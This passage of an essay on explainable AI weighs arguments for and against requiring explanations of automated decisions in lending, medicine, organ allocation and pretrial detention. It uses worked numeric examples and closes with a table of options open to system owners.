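The third step is the weakest. Babic and colleagues reply that people can agree on which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. For example, a law school might decide to admit students based only on college grades and entrance test scores, but still need data to learn how to combine them to identify the most talented applicants.

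Ana's lender has the same problem. Suppose another applicant, Ben, earns 39,000 euros, has spent one year in his job and owes 6,000 euros. If a year in the job is worth two points, Ben scores 35 and Ana 34, but if it is worth three, Ana scores 39 and Ben 36. Ana's scores include the four-point deduction, which doesn't apply to Ben because he earns more than 35,000 euros. Both formulas use only income, debt and time in the job, and the lender can't tell which is better without looking at who repaid.

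Knowing which factors are forbidden is enough to reject some decisions, though it is even further from knowing the right rule, since excluding race, religion and height leaves countless formulas open. An employee who sees that the model took points off for height can overrule it without offering a better formula. Often a reviewer only has to recognise one forbidden factor, so the dilemma is wrong to assume that she must know every factor that may count.

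Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, makes a broader objection. People can tell, for the right reasons, whether someone drives well, but nobody can write down complete rules for driving. Researchers turned to machine learning because so many human abilities are like this. The objection is convincing for perception and skill but less so for lending, where an institution is supposed to have a policy. If a lender can't state its policy even roughly, it is hard to see how its employees could apply it equally to everyone.

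These replies defend the use of machine learning, but not the use of opaque models. A training procedure can set the weight for each year in a job and still give the lender a formula short enough to print in a letter. The dilemma is therefore strongest as an argument against models that nobody can read. Robbins (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, advising owners to avoid black-box models whenever they need interpretability.

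An explanation can also teach people which considerations are acceptable. Robbins gives the example of a diagnostic model that relies on a very specific eye colour. Doctors couldn't say at first whether this was a good reason, but researchers could test it, and if it held up, doctors could then use it. Robbins therefore considers explainable AI valuable for research but not morally required.

Herzog argues that explicable systems strengthen the ethical principles of medicine both in the contact between patient and doctor and over the longer term, through what people learn from them. Herzog therefore rejects the attitude that whatever heals is right. That seems fair, since future patients benefit when doctors find out why a diagnosis works. But the research may take years, so it does less for the patient whose diagnosis today depends on her eye colour.

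### Results that someone can check

In the 2025 paper, Robbins divides AI outputs by whether anyone can verify them. A biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous, an identity card shows whether face recognition software named the right person, and the result of a game shows whether a move worked. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, it made a move that a human player would have had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. The move looked strange at first but turned out to be brilliant. Robbins sees no ethical need for explanations in such cases, because people can keep control by checking the result.

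Even if a new employee does well, nobody can tell from that whether the hiring software picked the best candidate, because someone the employer rejected might have done better.

Being able to verify a result matters less than verifying it in time. If the police arrest a man because of a face match and don't check his identity card until the next morning, he has already spent a night in a cell. Refusing a loan or detaining a defendant also prevents the prediction from being tested, because the applicant can't show that she would have repaid and the defendant can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble.

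A lender can partly get round this by approving a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it would refuse 6,000 applicants a year, picks 120 of them at random and lends each one 2,000 euros. If 90 repay in full and 30 repay nothing, the lender loses 60,000 euros and learns that about three-quarters of the people it turns away would have repaid, give or take eight percentage points. A regulator could then see how unreliable the refusals are, though nobody could tell whether Ana would have repaid. A court can't experiment so freely, since the people it releases might hurt someone.

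Robbins argues that after-the-fact explanations can't make up for the lack of an adequate one. Nobody understands the model's patterns, so nobody can judge a translation of them into words, just as a reader who knows no German can't judge a translation from German. This argument goes too far, because an auditor who can't read the model can still run it to check a counterfactual. The reader could likewise test a doubtful translation by asking the German speaker more questions.

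Robbins's argument is stronger when it concerns unfair influences. A model may combine an address, a name and other seemingly harmless details into a proxy for race that no one has a word for. An explanation could accurately list each input's share of the result without showing an employee that this had happened.

### Reliability in place of explanation

Alex London proposes testing whether a system works instead of asking how it works. Buijsman quotes his examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century while still uncertain why it works. Other treatments had a convincing theory behind them but harmred patients. London thinks a model that does well in rigorous tests deserves the same trust as aspirin, and that preferring a less accurate model because doctors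 can explain it will leave some diseases undiagnosed.

*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes how other critics of explainability have refined this position. Durán and Jongsma count a system as reliable only if expert knowledge also supports it. Software that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail their standard even if it scored well in a test, because experts have no reason to think that faces reveal criminality. Krishnan adds that owners can detect discrimination by comparing results between groups, without explaining the model.

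The comparison with drugs has weaknesses. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports one rebuttal, that a model's performance may not carry over to new settings as well as a drug's effect does. People often take a drug's effect in a trial as a guide to ordinary care, but a model can do much worse in another hospital in the same city because the patients or the records there are different. An owner who relies on tests therefore has to repeat them locally.

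A model that tests well can also contain a dangerous rule. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023) discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. It would have passed a test on the hospital's own past records, because those patients did die less often, thanks to intensive care. To discover the mistake by testing alone, the hospital would have had to track what happened when doctors acted on the ratings, and patients might have died in the meantime. A doctor who could read the model's rule would have objected immediately.

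High accuracy may also mean little to the person in front of the judge. Suppose a court uses a tool on 1,000 defendants, 100 of whom would reoffend if released, and the tool classifies 90% of each group correctly. It flags 90 of the 100 who would reoffend, but also 90 of the 900 who would not, so half of the people it flags would not have reoffended, even though the tool is 90% accurate. A patient whose aspirin doesn't work can tell her doctor that she still has a headache, but a man who is wrongly detained has no comparable evidence that the tool was wrong. The court can truthfully answer him that its tool is usually right.

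### Why the people who decide need explanations

Buijsman (2026) accepts, for the sake of argument, that only results matter, and still finds a reason to want explanations. In serious decisions a person usually has the final say, so an accurate model doesn't guarantee an accurate decision. In one experiment Buijsman describes, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without help, they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from a system that was 86% accurate, they were right 53.9% of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed with them.

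Recruiters can also trust a system too much. In a study of 181 recruiters who each evaluated 44 job candidates, those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. They spent less time on each candidate, apparently because they trusted the better system to do the work. Telling people how accurate a system is doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, people told that a system was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people told it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time.

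It is less clear that explanations would help. Buijsman admits that the common kinds, such as feature attributions and counterfactuals, have made little or no difference in experiments like these. A few studies found an improvement when researchers designed the explanation to make the answer easier to check. In another experiment, where a chatbot helped participants with reasoning puzzles, those who saw only its answers kept relying on it just as heavily after the answers got worse. Explanations seemed to reduce the risk of such overreliance.

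This evidence corrects London's position more than it refutes it. An owner has to test the model together with the people who use it, and Buijsman agrees that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions when tested this way, its results give no reason to reject it. But someone who got one of the lender's bad decisions may still want to dispute it. She needs to see her record to dispute the facts, and she needs to know the lender's reasoning to dispute that, which a test result doesn't show.

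### Automating only the approvals

Buijsman proposes giving opaque systems tasks in which nobody has to refer to them to explain a decision. For example, one system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them, rather than predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor then bases her diagnosis on the tests, which she understands and can explain.

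A health insurer instead uses software to score each claim and automatically pays those that score high enough. Employees assess the rest without AI, treating them as complicated cases, and pay a sizeable share of them. A claimant can therefore get the reasons for a rejection from the employee who made it.

Ana's lender could copy the insurer by having a loan officer review every application that scores below 40. If 6,000 of its 20,000 applicants a year score that low and each review takes half an hour, the lender needs 3,000 hours of work a year, or about two full-time employees. An officer reading Ana's bank statements might well notice that two identical loans were a single loan counted twice.

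Under this arrangement, a loan officer soon realizes that every file she gets belongs to someone with a low score, and she may start looking for reasons to refuse. The lender can counter this by mixing in some files that passed. Applicants who resemble earlier borrowers will also get their money in seconds while others wait for days, so the lender should check who is waiting.

A more basic limit is that automatic approval harms nobody else only if there is enough for everyone. Approving Ben's loan doesn't stop Ana from getting one. But if a company has ten jobs and its software fills eight of them automatically, the software has also turned down everyone else for those eight. The same is true of organs for transplant.

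### Justification in place of explanation

Babic and colleagues think that people who demand explanations mostly want something else. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has an infectious disease and knows the blood service will test for it. This explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

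Methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to provide something like the model's motivating reasons, but Babic and colleagues argue that they can't, because they only approximate the model afterwards. Normative reasons are available even if the model stays opaque, since people can ask whether a decision was right without knowing what produced it. An appeal judge similarly examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to find out what he was thinking. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a reliable system if they can justify it, even when nobody can explain it.

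Their main case is an algorithm that ranks patients for kidney transplants when there aren't enough kidneys for everyone who needs one. It places a man named Tom fairly low. To justify his place, the people in charge would compare how badly he and the others need a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed, how well each patient would cope with major surgery, and how many years of good life each could expect. They might also hold that race and religion must not count, whatever the consequences.

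Babic and colleagues then make the case extreme. Of the 100 patients in the queue, 50 are Black, in their twenties and in good health, and 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The algorithm gives the white patients places 1 to 50 and the Black patients places 51 to 100, with Tom in place 57. They find this hard to justify, but consider one possible justification, that the hospital drew the order at random. They leave open whether a fair procedure can justify such a lopsided result, but suspect that the answer varies, since a lottery might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but seems wrong for organs in ordinary circumstances.

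Tom would more urgently want to know whether the draw was random at all. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 of 100 places go to white patients, and only one puts all the white patients first. A fair draw would almost never do this, so he would have good reason to suspect that something else had determined the order. He would have to find out what happened, because the arguments for lotteries can't settle that question.

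The same difficulty appears in another example from Babic and colleagues, in which doctors treat the sickest patients first in a flu outbreak, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The difference might be acceptable if the white patients are sicker, but probably not if doctors are missing the illness in Black patients. Someone has to investigate the cause before anyone can judge the policy. Babic and colleagues also note an exception to the comparison with appeal judges in a footnote, where they say that motives would matter if the trial judge had taken a bribe. A rule that race must never count is also about what influences the ranking, so a hospital can't show that it followed the rule just by listing good reasons for the result.

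*“Just” accuracy?* also argues that fair procedure demands explainability when AI allocates medical resources. It therefore seems that a justification can replace a step-by-step account of the software, but that some knowledge of what influences the software is still necessary.

A justification is still more useful than a test result to a patient in Tom's position, because he can argue with it. If the hospital ranks people by expected years of good life, an older patient can object that this will always put her near the end of the queue. But a justification of the whole queue won't reveal that a laboratory confused Tom's blood sample with someone else's. To find and correct that mistake, he needs to see his record and have the hospital rank him again with the right results.

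### What a justification would look like for a refused loan

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* makes a similar argument about credit scoring. It calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because the lender formally complies with the law while the applicant learns nothing she can use. The paper compares much of explainable AI to a judge disclosing which neurons fired while she decided a case, which nobody expects of her. But a judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert decided. Similarly, a bank that buys a score can't tell Ana only that the scoring company gave her 34.

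According to the paper, a lender should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in an argument. Suppose Ana's lender wrote that it had recorded an income of 34,000 euros and debts of 6,000, that 9% of its past customers with such figures had defaulted, and that its policy is to refuse anyone whose risk is above 5%. Ana could see that the debt figure was wrong, since she owes only 3,000. She could also ask how many customers the 9% was based on, or point out that the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about her finances.

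This is much better than a chart of Shapley values. However, the paper is too quick to call formulas and weights useless to the person who receives them. Ana needs the formula to show that she should have scored 41, and a debt adviser could do the calculation for her if she found it difficult.

Justifications can also be made up. The paper suggests that language models could write them from the details of each case, with a layer of logical rules added because the models sometimes invent facts. That would be cheap, but a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any decision. A lender could test for this by having the software justify both approving and refusing each of 100 applicants. If experienced loan officers found both sets of justifications equally convincing, the justifications would be no evidence that the refusals were right.

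Someone in detention needs a justification specific to him. A court that defends its risk tool by pointing to lower crime rates has justified a policy, but it still owes the defendant reasons for detaining him. If its only reason is his score, the court is again telling him just that the tool is usually right.

### The choices open to an owner

An owner who can't explain a decision well enough has four main choices and can combine some of them.

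| Choice | Conditions under which it makes sense | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the system and the prediction | There is no good reason to think that the data reveal what the owner wants to know, or mistakes would be severe and nobody would discover them | The owner loses any benefit and may need another way to protect people |
| Use fixed rules or a short trained formula | People broadly agree on what may count, and the owner has accurate records of it | Some loss of accuracy, and bad results in unusual cases unless someone can make exceptions |
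| Use an opaque system after testing and justifying it | The owner can observe the results, tests the system with its own staff and population, and can reverse mistakes | Repeated tests, compensation, and some people who never learn why they lost |
| Return the decision to people | They have the time, evidence and authority to decide, and they record their reasons | Salaries, delays, and decisions that vary with who makes them |

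If faces don't reveal criminality, a police officer who studies the photographs will do no better than the software, so the police should stop trying to predict criminality from faces rather than hand the task to an officer.

Fixed rules suit Ana's loan, and the lender could still have an employee look at each refusal. But fixed rules don't protect people if the rules are bad, as Robodebt showed. An owner who chooses fixed rules should therefore publish them, have a lawyer confirm that they are legal, and let someone override them when they produce an absurd result.

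An opaque system is easiest to defend when it answers a narrow question that someone can later check, and people decide what to do with the answer. Suppose a hospital ranks patients for a kidney by a published formula:

points = years on the waiting list + 10 × estimated chance that the kidney still works after five years

An opaque model supplies the estimate, and the hospital can compare the model's past estimates with patients' outcomes. The formula contains the moral choice of how much a year of waiting should count against a better chance of success, and anyone can argue about that choice. If Tom has waited four years and his estimate is 0.6, he has 10 points. He can see that the estimate is holding him back and ask a doctor to check the test results behind it. If one of them was wrong and the estimate rises to 0.8, he has 12 points. Tom and the doctor may never learn why the model produced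 0.6, so the hospital also needs a procedure for cases where the data are correct but a doctor disagrees with the estimate.

For detention, returning the decision to people seems best, even though it is the most expensive option. A judge can question the defendant, hear his lawyer and give reasons that a higher court can review. The judge may be wrong or prejudiced, but the defendant can respond to the judge's claims about him. If there are too few judges, people will wait in custody for a hearing, so the court also needs a rule for cases not heard in time. The fairer rule is probably to release the defendant unless the prosecution can show a specific danger.
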